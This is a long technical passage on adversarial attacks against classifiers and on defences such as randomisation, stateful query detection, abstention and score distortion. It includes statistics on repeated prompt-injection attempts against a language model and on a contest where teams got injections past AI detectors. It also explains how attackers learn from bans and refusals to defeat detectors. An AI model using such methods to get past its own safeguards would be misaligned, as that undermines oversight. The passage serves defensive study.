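The threshold theorem gives a good deterministic classifier for any mixture, but it doesn't guarantee that there is a best one. There might be an endless series of classifiers, each slightly better than the last. Pydi and Jog ruled this out for two labels by proving that some deterministic classifier attains the lowest possible adversarial risk. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri proved a similar result. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explain that the two results differ in which classifiers they allow. Pydi and Jog allow all "Lebesgue measurable" classifiers, while Awasthi, Frank and Mohri allow all "universally measurable" ones. Both sets include any rule that someone could program.

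The threshold theorem implies that no mixture can beat this best classifier. So if several classifiers tie for best, an attacker almost never has to guess which of them he faces, because if he had to guess more often, choosing between them by coin toss would beat them all.

Real defenders choose from much smaller families, such as linear classifiers or neural networks of a certain size. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a condition under which mixing still does not help. A classifier's positive region is the set of inputs it labels positive. Suppose that for any two classifiers in the family, the family also contains one whose positive region is the union of theirs and one whose positive region is the intersection. Then no mixture of finitely many members has a lower risk than the family's own members can achieve, because unions and intersections are enough to build any vote. For example,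 at least two of the classifiers A, B and C label an input positive if A and B both do, or A and C, or B and C. The family therefore contains every threshold classifier that the theorem could produce.

A spam filter that scores each message and blocks everything above a cut-off satisfies the condition. The union of two such rules is the rule with the lower cut-off, and their intersection is the rule with the higher one. Choosing the cut-off at random therefore can't reduce the filter's adversarial risk. The random threshold in Roussillon and Loiseau's game is useful because their attackers lose something when the defender detects them. The classifiers in the three-point example don't satisfy the condition, because they label opposite ends of the line positive and no single cut-off gives the union of both ends.

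### A better classifier outside the family

Linear classifiers in the plane don't satisfy the condition either, since two half-planes usually overlap in a wedge. They are the family in the four-input example mentioned earlier, in which Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found a mixture that beats every single member. The attacker can move each input by up to 1:

| Input | True label | Share of all inputs |
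|---|---|---|
| Centre, at (0, 1) | Positive | 1/2 |
| Left, at (−2.7, 1.1) | Negative | 1/6 |
| Right, at (2.7, 1.1) | Negative | 1/6 |
| Bottom, at (0, −2) | Negative | 1/6 |

To protect an input, a linear classifier must label it correctly and keep its boundary more than a distance of 1 from it. No linear classifier can protect the centre input and two of the negative inputs at once. The best ones protect the centre and one negative input, which gives a risk of 1/3. Any linear classifier that leaves the centre unprotected has a risk of at least 1/2.

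The mixture is an equal-probability random choice between two mirror-image linear classifiers. Both protect the centre. One also protects the left input but misclassifies the right one, and the other does the reverse. The attacker can fool either classifier on the bottom input, but no single alteration fools both. He therefore succeeds half the time on each of the three negative inputs and never on the centre, so the risk is 1/4. A defender who can use only linear classifiers should use this mixture.

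She can do better still if she can run both classifiers on every input. Suppose she labels an input positive only when both classifiers do. The attacker can't change the label of the centre input, because both classifiers label it correctly however it is altered. On the left and right inputs, one classifier gives the correct label under every alteration. On the bottom input, no alteration makes both wrong, so the risk is zero. The opposite rule, which labels an input positive when either classifier does, fails on all three negative inputs and has a risk of 1/2. The average of the two risks is 1/4, as the theorem requires.

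So the defender may not need to train a better classifier, because she can assemble one from those she already has. But she has to know which vote to use, since the wrong one in this example has twice the mixture's risk. She can work this out on paper for four inputs, but for neural networks she would have to measure each vote's risk by attacking it, and the methods that find good attacks on a mixture don't necessarily work on votes. If she can't tell which vote is better and picks one at random each time, she is using the mixture again.

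### Three or more labels

With two labels, any threshold $\alpha$ gives a definite answer, because an input is positive if $h(x)$ exceeds $\alpha$ and negative otherwise. With three labels, a mixture might assign them probabilities of ½, ½ and 0 at some point. A threshold below ½ then selects two labels, and a threshold of ½ or more selects none. A deterministic classifier has to pick one of the two likely labels, and the attacker can then get inputs with the other label misclassified by moving them to that point.

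*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) gives an example in which randomising is strictly better than any deterministic classifier. In a simple version, three equally common inputs from different classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides 1.9 long, and the attacker can move each input by up to 1. He can bring any two inputs together at the midpoint between them, which is 0.95 from each. He can't bring all three together, because even the centre of the triangle is about 1.10 from every corner.

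A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint a single label, so it is wrong about at least one of the two inputs that can reach it. It can therefore protect at most one of the three inputs, and its risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that always gives the same label has a risk of exactly 2/3.

Where the reachable regions of two inputs overlap, the randomising defender tosses a coin to choose between their classes. Everywhere else within reach of an input, only one class is possible, and she answers with that. The attacker's chance of success is never more than 1/2, so the risk is 1/2.

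To see that she can't do any better, let $q_i$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer that the attacker can force on input $i$. The attacker can move any two inputs to the same point, where the probabilities of the different labels add up to 1. So no two of the $q_i$ can add up to more than 1:

$$q_1+q_2\le1,\qquad q_2+q_3\le1,\qquad q_1+q_3\le1$$

Adding these inequalities and halving gives $q_1+q_2+q_3\le\tfrac32$, so the average per input is at most $\tfrac12$. For a deterministic classifier, each $q_i$ is either 0 or 1, so at most one can be 1 and the average is at most $\tfrac13$.

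Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that this defence is an ordinary mixture of six deterministic classifiers. Each ranks the three classes in a different order and gives every point the highest-ranked class that can reach it. All six are perfectly accurate when nobody attacks and have a risk of 2/3 when someone does. Drawing one at random lowers the risk under attack to 1/2 and adds no errors when nobody attacks.

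The classes needn't be equally common for randomising to reduce the risk, but the most common must make up less than half of all inputs. If the shares are 45%, 30% and 25%, the best deterministic classifier protects the largest class and has a risk of 55%, compared with 50% for the randomised defence. If the largest class makes up 60%, the defender should protect only that class, which gives a risk of 40%.

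### When all three can meet

Randomising stops helping if the attacker can move all three inputs to the same point. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place three equally common inputs at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They measure distance by adding the horizontal and vertical changes, and let the attacker move each input by up to 1. All three can reach (0, 0), where any answer is right for only a third of them on average. The lowest possible risk is therefore 2/3, even with randomising, and always giving the same answer achieves it.

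If the input at (−1, 0) lies even slightly further left, it no longer shares any reachable point with the others. The defender can then always protect it, and the other two inputs form a two-label problem in which she does not need to randomise. The lowest possible risk falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Kim and Kwon use this jump to argue that a hard limit on alterations makes adversarial risk difficult to estimate from a sample, since a tiny error in the data can change the answer greatly.

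### Where randomising can help

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to any finite list of inputs. Two inputs conflict if they have different labels and the attacker can move both to the same point. A deterministic defender chooses which inputs to protect and can't protect two that conflict. A randomising defender can protect inputs partially, by giving each a guaranteed probability of a correct answer. The only constraint is that these probabilities can't add up to more than 1 for any group of inputs that all have different labels and that the attacker can move to the same point.

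The paper identifies two patterns of conflict that can make randomising worthwhile. In the first, every two inputs in a group can meet but the whole group can't, as in the triangle. The second involves rings. Suppose five equally common inputs form a ring and each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, because any three would include neighbours, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can protect each input with probability 1/2, so its risk is 1/2. Longer rings with an odd number of inputs work the same way, as do the reverse patterns, in which inputs conflict exactly where those in an odd ring don't. If the conflicts include none of these patterns, randomising can't help, however common each input is.

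This is another reason randomising never helps with two labels. Positive and negative inputs must alternate around a ring of conflicts, so the ring has an even number of inputs. A deterministic classifier can then protect every other input, which is already half of them.

The type of limit on the attacker also matters. The usual limit for small photographs applies to each colour value separately, so the region within reach of a photograph is a many-dimensional box. If every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group shares a point, because this is true of intervals on a line and the attacker can choose each colour value independently. This limit therefore rules out the triangle but not odd rings. The triangle is also impossible in Kim and Kwon's example, where the regions are squares standing on a corner.

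Randomising can have a large advantage in theory. If ten equally common classes have one input each, and the attacker can move any two inputs, but never three, to the same point, the best deterministic classifier has a risk of 90% and the best randomised one 50%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) prove that, with enough classes and dimensions, the difference can get arbitrarily close to 50 percentage points, even under the limit used for photographs.

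It is hard to tell how much the best randomised and best deterministic defences differ for a particular set of inputs. The defender can find the best randomised defence efficiently with linear programming. Finding the best deterministic one means solving a set packing problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. She may choose a randomised defence because it is easier to find, even when an equally good deterministic classifier exists.

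But all these examples depend on inputs with different labels being close together. If no two inputs conflict, some deterministic classifier has zero risk, however many labels there are. Under the usual limit of 0.031, two photographs conflict only if no colour value differs between them by more than about 6% of its range, which would make them look nearly identical. Photographs of different things are probably rarely that similar. If so, most errors that image classifiers make under attack come from flaws in the classifiers rather than conflicts in the data, and a better deterministic classifier could in principle avoid them.

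## The case that randomness helps patient attackers

The risks in the triangle example assume that the attacker submits each input only once. Suppose he moves an input to the midpoint between two classes, where the randomising defender chooses between them by tossing a coin. If he can resubmit the same input after each failure, he has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts. A deterministic classifier that classified the input correctly the first time would give the same answer on every later attempt.

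Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, advise defenders to avoid randomness whenever possible, partly because it helps a *persistent* attacker, who may submit the same input again and needs only one success. They call his advantage the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. He can succeed without knowing how the classifier works or improving his input between attempts, as long as attempts are safe and take little effort or money.

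### Surviving every attempt

Suppose a randomised defence labels an input correctly with probability $p$ and makes a fresh, independent draw each time. The probability that it is right $N$ times in a row is $p^N$. With $p=0.99$ and $N=100$,

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

so a defence that is wrong on this input only once in a hundred times will probably let it through within a hundred attempts. To have a 99% chance of surviving them all, it could be wrong only about once in 10,000 times.

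The defender could instead make one draw in advance and use it for every prediction, for example by fixing the random seed. The probability that this draw gets the input right stays at 0.99 however often the attacker tries. Lucas and colleagues write the comparison as $p^N\le q$, where $q$ is the accuracy of the deterministic version. The inequality holds on average over the draws she might have fixed, but not for every input. One time in a hundred, the fixed draw gets this input wrong, and the attacker then succeeds on every attempt.

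### Resubmitting photographs

Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test photograph from CIFAR-10. To simulate votes of $n$ copies, they shuffled the results, divided them into groups of $n$ and took the most common label in each group. The share of groups with the right label gave them $p$ for that photograph, which they used to calculate its chance of surviving $N$ attempts. They compared this with a fixed-seed version, which adds the same noise every time and so is either always right or always wrong about a given photograph.

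The simulated attacker only resubmitted the same photographs. As the number of attempts increased, the randomised version's accuracy fell, while the fixed-seed version's stayed level. The randomised version was less robust at every vote size tested, from a single copy to the 100 copies that the method's inventors used.

Larger votes reduce the danger for most inputs. Suppose there are two labels and a single noisy copy gets the right label 90% of the time. With one copy per prediction, the defence has almost no chance of surviving 100 attempts. With a vote of five copies its chance is 42%, and with eleven it is 97%. But if a single copy is right only 55% of the time, a vote of eleven is right 63% of the time, and the attacker will probably succeed by the second attempt.

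*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that adding copies to a vote makes the result more reliably right on inputs that most copies get right, and more reliably wrong on inputs that most copies get wrong. As the vote grows, the defence behaves more like a deterministic classifier, with fixed mistakes that a discriminating attacker can exploit.

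### An even spread is the worst defence against free retries

In the one-attempt payoff model, the discriminating attacker earns least when the defence errs equally often on every input. But that same defence suits him best if he can retry without penalty. When every input has a 10% chance of error, he can eventually get any of them through, whereas a deterministic classifier with the same error rate lets through at most one in ten, however often he retries.

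Real randomised defences lie between these extremes. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues submitted each of 512 CIFAR-10 photographs ten times to DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. On unaltered photographs, DiffPure and its classifier were right 90.98% of the time on average, but they were right all ten times on only 76.56% of the photographs. If every photograph had carried the same risk of error, that figure would have been only 39%, so the errors must have been concentrated on a minority of photographs. On larger photographs from ten easily distinguished categories, the gap was much smaller, with 97.03% average accuracy and 95.31% of photographs classified correctly all ten times.

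Wang and colleagues then altered the CIFAR-10 photographs within the usual limit. Average accuracy fell to 42.54%, and only 22.66% of the photographs were classified correctly in all ten submissions. Submitting each altered photograph once therefore gives an accuracy about twice as high as the defence achieves against an attacker with ten attempts. Wang and colleagues advise defenders to test with at least as many submissions as an attacker could make.

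Such a test has to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of luck. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that its own random classifier will probably reject even an unaltered image at least once if someone submits it often enough.

Language models show a similar unevenness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of an older Anthropic model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some cases were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts helped less in those cases.

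### One success or many

The argument about persistence doesn't contradict the case for mixtures. A mixture can lower adversarial risk, which counts the expected errors from one submission per input, and still raise the probability of at least one error in a series of attempts, which is what the Nag Factor concerns.

The right measure depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to log in to another person's account, the example Wang and colleagues use, needs only one success. A login system can lock the attacker out after a few failures, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that filters for spam, phishing and child sexual abuse material often keep no record of earlier attempts, so attackers can retry as often as they like.

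But some attackers who can retry need more than one success. A spammer who sends the same message to 1,000 people earns more when more of them receive it. If a randomised filter errs on that message 10% of the time, about 100 copies arrive. A deterministic filter delivers every copy or none, and a spammer who can test the message first will send it only if it gets through. Against this spammer, the expected number of errors is the right measure, and fixed mistakes are more dangerous than random ones.

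An attacker may also get new attempts without doing anything more. If someone puts a patterned sticker on a stop sign, each passing car that uses a randomised classifier gives him another random draw. This makes him a persistent attacker if he wants any car at all to miss the sign, but he may get only one chance if he is after a particular car.

### When retrying hurts the defender

The payoff model shows how expensive attempts must be before randomising is worthwhile. Let an error again be worth 1 and each attempt cost $\lambda$. The attacker can now retry, with a fresh independent draw each time, but he can win only one prize per input. (The following calculations are illustrations, like the earlier ones.)

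Suppose the defence errs with probability $e$ on every input. A failed attempt doesn't change the odds of the next one, so if the first attempt is worth making, he should continue until he succeeds. That takes $1/e$ attempts on average and costs $\lambda/e$, so he earns

$$1-\frac{\lambda}{e}\quad\text{if }\lambda<e,\qquad\text{and }0\text{ otherwise}$$

Against a deterministic classifier, retrying is useless. If the attacker can't choose his input, the discriminating attacker still earns $e(1-\lambda)$ on average. Randomising is worse for the defender when

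$$1-\frac{\lambda}{e}>e(1-\lambda)$$

Collecting the terms in $\lambda$ gives $1-e>\lambda(1-e^2)/e$, and dividing by $1-e$ gives the threshold:

$$\lambda<\frac{e}{1+e}$$

For $e=0.1$ the threshold is about 0.09:

| Cost of an attempt, $\lambda$ | Even errors, one attempt | Even errors, unlimited retries | Deterministic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.099 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.095 |
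| 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.091 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.070 |

When $e$ is small, the threshold is almost equal to $e$. So, as a rule of thumb, spreading errors evenly is the worse choice whenever the resulting defence is worth attacking. A defence that errs one time in a thousand is safe from a persistent attacker only if the prize is worth less to him than about a thousand attempts.

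The defender has no reason to randomise against an attacker who doesn't know the correctness bit. Against the deterministic classifier, this attacker makes one attempt if $e>\lambda$, earning $e-\lambda$ on average, and gives up if it fails. Against even errors he earns $(e-\lambda)/e$ on average, which is ten times as much when $e=0.1$.

Retries help an attacker more against a mixture of a few classifiers than against a perfectly even spread. In the earlier example with $\lambda=0.3$, a coin toss between two classifiers that never make the same mistake reduced the attacker's payoff from 0.07 to 0.04. If he can retry, he needs two attempts on average to succeed on an input that one of them gets wrong. He nets 0.4 on each such input, and these are a fifth of all inputs, so his payoff is 0.08, which is more than he gets against either classifier alone. With three such classifiers he earns 0.03,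 and with four he still earns nothing. In general, if all the errors fall on inputs that the mixture gets wrong with probability $p$, randomising hurts the defender when $\lambda$ is below $p/(1+p)$, which is 1/3 for two classifiers and 1/5 for four.

A loose limit on retries still helps the defender. With even errors, $e=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, an attacker who gets two attempts against the randomised classifier earns 0.095, the same as against the deterministic one. With ten attempts he earns 0.33.

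*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams tried to get prompt injections past several detectors. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, while those that beat a language model acting as judge averaged 506. These numbers varied enormously between teams and leave out those that never succeeded. But if each submission takes time or money, two defences that attackers can eventually beat may still offer very different protection.

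### Attackers who can choose their input

The threshold applies to attackers who can't choose their input, such as the pirate with the boxing match. A malware author who can search freely for a version the scanner misses earns $1-\lambda$ against the deterministic classifier.

No randomised defence can give him more than $1-\lambda$, because he can't do better than succeed on his first attempt. Against even errors, searching doesn't help him, and he earns $1-\lambda/e$. At $\lambda=0.05$ and $e=0.1$, that is 0.5 instead of 0.95. Randomising is therefore never worse for the defender against an attacker who can search freely, provided that the deterministic classifier has at least one mistake for him to find. If attempts are free as well, he always wins the prize against either defence.

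### Learning the odds by asking repeatedly

Besides repeating his final attempt, the persistent attacker can repeat queries while he is still looking for a good alteration, so that the randomness averages out. If a classifier is right half the time on some input, 100 queries with that input will usually return between 40 and 60 right answers.

Many older query attacks don't account for random answers. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, tested one on handwritten digits. The attack uses only the classifier's labels to search for the smallest alteration that changes them. When the researchers replaced one answer in twenty with a random wrong label, the alterations it found were nearly four times as large, and at one in ten they were six times as large. Repeating every query three times and taking a majority vote helped, but at one in ten the alterations were still twice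 their original size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then designed an attack that estimates how noisy the classifier's answers are and adjusts the number of queries to match. Its alterations were as small as those against a classifier without noise. They also tried it on small photographs and on several published defences, including ones that add noise to the input or crop it at random, and concluded that the defences gave almost no extra protection. They measured how far an input must move before the true label and a wrong one become equally likely. At that point a single attempt succeeds about half the time, so a persistent attacker would need about two attempts.

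The randomness did increase the number of queries the attack needed, which could reach a million at high noise levels. This was manageable in the laboratory, where an attack on one digit took about a minute on a single graphics card. Against an online service that charged a hundredth of a cent per query, a million queries would cost $100, and the service might notice so many requests.

Noise can be a real obstacle to an attacker with a smaller query budget. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that noise makes the attacker's measurements of the distance to the decision boundary unreliable. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested attacks on 1,000 photographs that their classifiers labelled correctly. The attacker was allowed 2,500 queries per photograph and could see the classifier's scores as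 well as its labels. Without a defence, one of the classifiers was right on only 1.6% of the photographs after the attack. With random noise added to the input, it was right on 53.1%, even against the most effective of four versions of the attack. However, the noise also made it mislabel 4.2% of the photographs when nobody attacked.

Fu and colleagues instead propose a defence that distorts the scores without changing the label. They built a deterministic and a random version, which performed almost equally well in their tests. They recommend the deterministic one because an attacker can bypass the random one more easily by repeating queries.

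Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness hinders attackers who have to learn about a classifier by querying it. Their advice is mainly for defences against attackers who can see the model's internals. Such an attacker can work out the odds without sending any queries, and then needs only enough attempts to get a favourable draw.

### What the defender gives up by fixing the draw

A defender who fixes the draw removes the benefit of retrying, but if the attacker learns the draw, he can tailor his alteration to it. Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that no alteration below a certain size will change the answer. Lucas and colleagues explain that the guarantee no longer holds if the noise is fixed and known to the attacker. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that defences like DiffPure lose most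 of their robustness when the attacker knows every random value the defence will use.

The defender can avoid using the same noise for everything by making the draw depend on the input. *ADS-C* (2026) does this to protect a model from people who train copies of it on its answers. It distorts each answer in a way that is fixed for that input, so someone who repeats a query learns nothing new. But any input whose label it changes will always get the wrong label. *ADS-C* argues that an outsider couldn't identify these inputs without access to the undistorted model. That may be true of someone who wants to copy the model and doesn't know the right answers. An attacker who knows the true label can recognise the mistake from a single answer and reuse that input for as long as the defender keeps the same draw.

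## The case for denying or pricing the attacker's knowledge

An attacker can reuse a classifier's mistake only if he finds out about it. A defender can therefore try to keep attackers from learning when the classifier is wrong, or make that knowledge expensive, instead of changing how it decides. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, call such measures "disinformation" and include honeypots (decoy systems) and random answers. They also give the standard objection, Kerckhoffs's principle that a defender should assume the attacker knows how her system works. The principle does allow her a small secret, such as a key, that she can replace if it leaks.

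The other difficulty is that attackers learn about a classifier through the same access that honest users have, so whatever the defender withholds from attackers she usually withholds from honest users too.

### Limiting or delaying feedback

The simplest measure is to tell users less. A service can return only a label instead of detailed scores, cap the number of queries, or drop a spam message without telling the sender. None of these stops a determined attacker. Lowd and Meek's spammer got his answers by sending messages to his own test account. Attackers who see only labels can still succeed, although Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that they often need tens of thousands of similar queries. A vendor who sells a scanner can't hide its answers from its buyers. Telling users less also hurts honest ones,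 because a sender whose invoice disappears into a spam folder doesn't know to phone instead.

Delaying the classifier's answers can be more effective than withholding them. If an attack needs 300 rounds of queries, each planned from the answers to the last, delaying each round's answers by a day makes the attack take about ten months. But few people would wait a day to find out whether their photograph has been accepted.

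The defender can avoid this problem by answering promptly and delaying only the punishment. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) propose banning accounts that send suspicious series of queries. The attacker can infer from the timing of a ban which query triggered it, and they calculate that he could gain about 5.6 bits of information about the detector from each banned account. If bans take effect only when an account's query count reaches a power of two, such as 64 or 128, he learns at most 4.4 bits from each ban (for accounts that make up to about a million queries). But he also gets extra queries before each ban, so he might need only half as many accounts. If the counts at which bans take effect are closer together, he gets at most 10% more queries, and the best attack in the paper would need 88 accounts instead of 97.

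Sethi and colleagues suggest revealing less by deploying a simpler classifier. A strict filter accepts only inputs that closely resemble legitimate ones, so an attacker who gets past it has learned what legitimate inputs look like. His attacks then blend in, and the defender has trouble noticing them or retraining the filter. A filter that uses fewer features is easier to get past, but the attacker learns nothing from it about the features it ignores, and his inputs may still look odd on those. The defender accepts more successful attacks in return for detecting them sooner.

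### Detecting series of similar queries

An attacker who alters an image by trial and error sends the classifier many near-copies of it, which most honest users have no reason to do. A "stateful" detector records past queries and looks for series of near-copies.

Chen and colleagues convert each image into 256 numbers, chosen so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. Their detector flags a query that is too close to its 50 nearest neighbours among the account's earlier queries. They set the threshold so that it would flag only 0.1% of ordinary training images. Two standard attacks triggered averages of 288 and 6,377 detections before they produced one successful image. They also tried attacks that disguise the similarity between queries. The best of these succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections, and the attacker would lose an account with each one.

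They also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to keep a single account if he somehow knew in advance which queries would give him away. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, he has to wait for the record to clear 97 times, which takes more than a year. If it stores his last 10,000 queries instead, he has to send filler queries to push the suspicious ones out. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the attack then costs about $1,500 for one image, compared with about $20 without the defence.

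The detector can't detect an attack that needs no queries, such as one the attacker prepares on his own model. Chen and colleagues therefore combine it with a form of adversarial training. This cut the success rate of one such attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%. An attacker who only looks for existing mistakes would therefore find one almost twice as fast. He would probably also escape detection while searching, because he can submit unrelated images. The detector could only catch him once he started resubmitting the mistake he had found.

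Chen and colleagues thought that learning about the detector from its bans would take thousands of fake accounts and was unlikely to work. Four years later, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that bans and refusals reveal enough to defeat this detector and three others. One of the three, Blacklight, refuses suspicious queries instead of banning anyone, and keeps a single record for all users so that opening new accounts doesn't help. When simulated attackers adjusted their queries to the detector's reactions, their success rate against the best defence rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. The researchers tried several changes to the detectors, but the attacks still succeeded at a high rate.

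*MalProtect* (2023) applies query histories to malware detection. In its tests, an attacker without inside knowledge got past earlier detectors of this kind at least 60% of the time in most cases, but past MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. It came out a month before Feng and colleagues' paper, so its figures probably don't cover the kind of attacker they describe, who learns from refusals.

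### False alarms

A detector that looks for similar queries will also flag some honest ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain the trade-off with a simple model. The detector sorts images into cells and flags any query that falls into the same cell as an earlier one. Each honest image should have a cell of its own, but with probability $\alpha$ it lands in the wrong one, which counts as a false alarm. Let $m$ be the probability that the attacker's random change moves an image from the centre of its cell into another cell. An image anywhere else in the cell is at least as easy to move out. The attacker escapes whenever his original image is in its proper cell and the altered copy isn't, so

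$$\text{detection rate}\le 1-m(1-\alpha)$$

If $m$ is 0.9, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 10.9% of altered copies, and one with a 20% rate catches at most 28%. These rates are per query, so an attacker who sends hundreds of queries may still trigger the detector at least once.

Hooda and colleagues also prove a more general bound, but even for a detector with no false alarms, it rules out very little unless the attacker's changes are about as large as the distance between two unrelated images. Their measurements are more informative. On samples of up to a million images from two collections, two existing detectors caught more attack queries only by raising more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker spread his queries further apart.

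Some honest users do send long series of similar images. A security camera, for example, produces thousands of nearly identical stills. Lee and colleagues mixed camera stills and ordinary photographs with queries from five attacks. On large photographs, Blacklight caught 91% of the attack queries with a false-alarm rate of 42%, mostly because of the stills. When the researchers tuned it for accuracy, the false alarms disappeared, but it caught only 54% of the attack queries. (The paper defines the false-alarm rate in two ways, so it could be either the share of honest queries flagged or the share of flags that were mistaken.)

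Their own detector adds a check for whether the classifier's scores drift in one direction over a series of queries. Scores tend to drift this way during an attack, because the attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, but they don't for camera stills. With this check, the detector caught all the attack queries on average, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. It also uses a secret random number when it compares images, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from its responses. In the researchers' tests, an attacker using the method of Feng and colleagues could avoid detection only by making changes so large that the attack failed.

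### Refusing doubtful inputs

A classifier can also decline to answer when it isn't confident, which researchers call abstention. Altered inputs often end up just across the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are almost equal. If the classifier refuses to answer there, the attacker has to move the input further past the boundary.

Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and the defender has it refuse the 100 inputs with the lowest confidence scores, 30 of which it would have got wrong. Errors fall from 50 to 20, but 70 users who would have received a correct answer now get none. Someone may have to check the refused inputs by hand, and an attacker can add to that work by deliberately submitting inputs likely to be refused.

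An attacker can also learn from a refusal that his input is close to the boundary. Feng and colleagues exploited refusals of similar queries rather than doubtful ones, but an attacker could presumably learn from either kind. Lee and colleagues describe a defence that instead counts the nearly tied inputs each account sends and flags accounts with many. They point out that an attacker whose queries have reached the boundary is probably close to succeeding already, and that he can split his queries among several accounts.

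Abstention doesn't prevent mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. A malware author who finds a malicious file that the scanner labels harmless with high confidence can keep using it.

### Misleading scores

Many attacks rely on the scores a classifier gives each label. The attacker alters the input and keeps the changes that shrink the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. A defender can mislead the attacker by changing the reported scores without changing the predicted label.

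An earlier defence of this type reported a larger margin whenever the true margin shrank slightly. With one image classifier, it kept accuracy at 79.9% against a standard attack, but accuracy fell to 17.5% when the attacker searched for larger margins instead. In response, Fu and colleagues developed the Dashed Line Defense, which is harder to defeat by reversing the search. It divides the range of possible margins into bands and each band into thin slices. The reported margin moves in the same direction as the true margin in every other slice, and in the opposite direction in the rest. The attacker can't tell which kind of slice the true margin is in, so a change that appears to help the attack may hurt it.

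The table shows the percentage of photographs still classified correctly in tests by Fu and colleagues, under whichever of four attack tactics did the most damage:

| Classifier | No defence | Random noise on the input | Improved version of the earlier defence | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6 | 53.1 | 36.8 | 60.9 |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1 | 53.8 | 41.5 | 66.3 |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1 | 73.0 | 56.3 | 81.4 |

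The most damaging tactic against the Dashed Line Defense was to accept some alterations that seemed to make the attack less likely to succeed. This tactic works badly even against an undefended WideResNet-50, which still classifies 58.1% of photographs correctly. So the defence helps mainly by making the better tactics useless, and someone might still invent a tactic that beats it.

The researchers also prove that an attacker who accepts only apparent improvements will almost never succeed against a random version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. Under their conditions, his chance is at most

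$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$$

where $\tau$ is the width of a band, $\epsilon$ limits how much the true margin can change in one step, and $p$ is the probability that the reported margin moves in the same direction as the true one. If $p=\tfrac12$, $\tau=6$ and $\epsilon=\tfrac12$, he needs eleven lucky draws in a row, a chance of about 1 in 2,000. In the experiments, though, such an attacker beat the random version on about 30% of photographs with WideResNet-50, so the conditions can't have held for many of them.

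An attacker can defeat the random version by repeating each query until he has seen both possible answers and can tell which is which. Fu and colleagues calculate that this takes only about five times as many queries. They didn't test the attack, and the true figure is probably lower. Their formula for the average number of repetitions, $1+1/(p(1-p))$, gives 5 when both answers are equally likely. The correct formula is $1/(p(1-p))-1$, which gives 3. With a fair coin, for example, the first toss shows one side, and it takes an average of two more to see the other.

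Honest users of the Dashed Line Defense get the same labels as before but less reliable scores. A hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a specialist, for example, might send the wrong ones. The defence also does nothing against attackers who ignore the scores and use only the labels.

### Deriving the random choice from a secret key

A defender can keep the benefits of a mixture without letting attackers retry by replacing the coin toss with a keyed function. The function takes a secret key and an input and returns a number that looks random to anyone without the key, and the defender uses this number to pick a classifier from the mixture. Repeating an input brings the same answer, as in *ADS-C*, but the attacker can't predict which classifier a new input will get.

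In the earlier example, the defender tosses a coin to choose between two classifiers that each err on a different 10% of inputs, and each attempt costs the attacker 0.3. The attacker earned 0.04 per opportunity with one attempt per input and 0.08 with unlimited retries. With a keyed choice, he earns 0.04 again.

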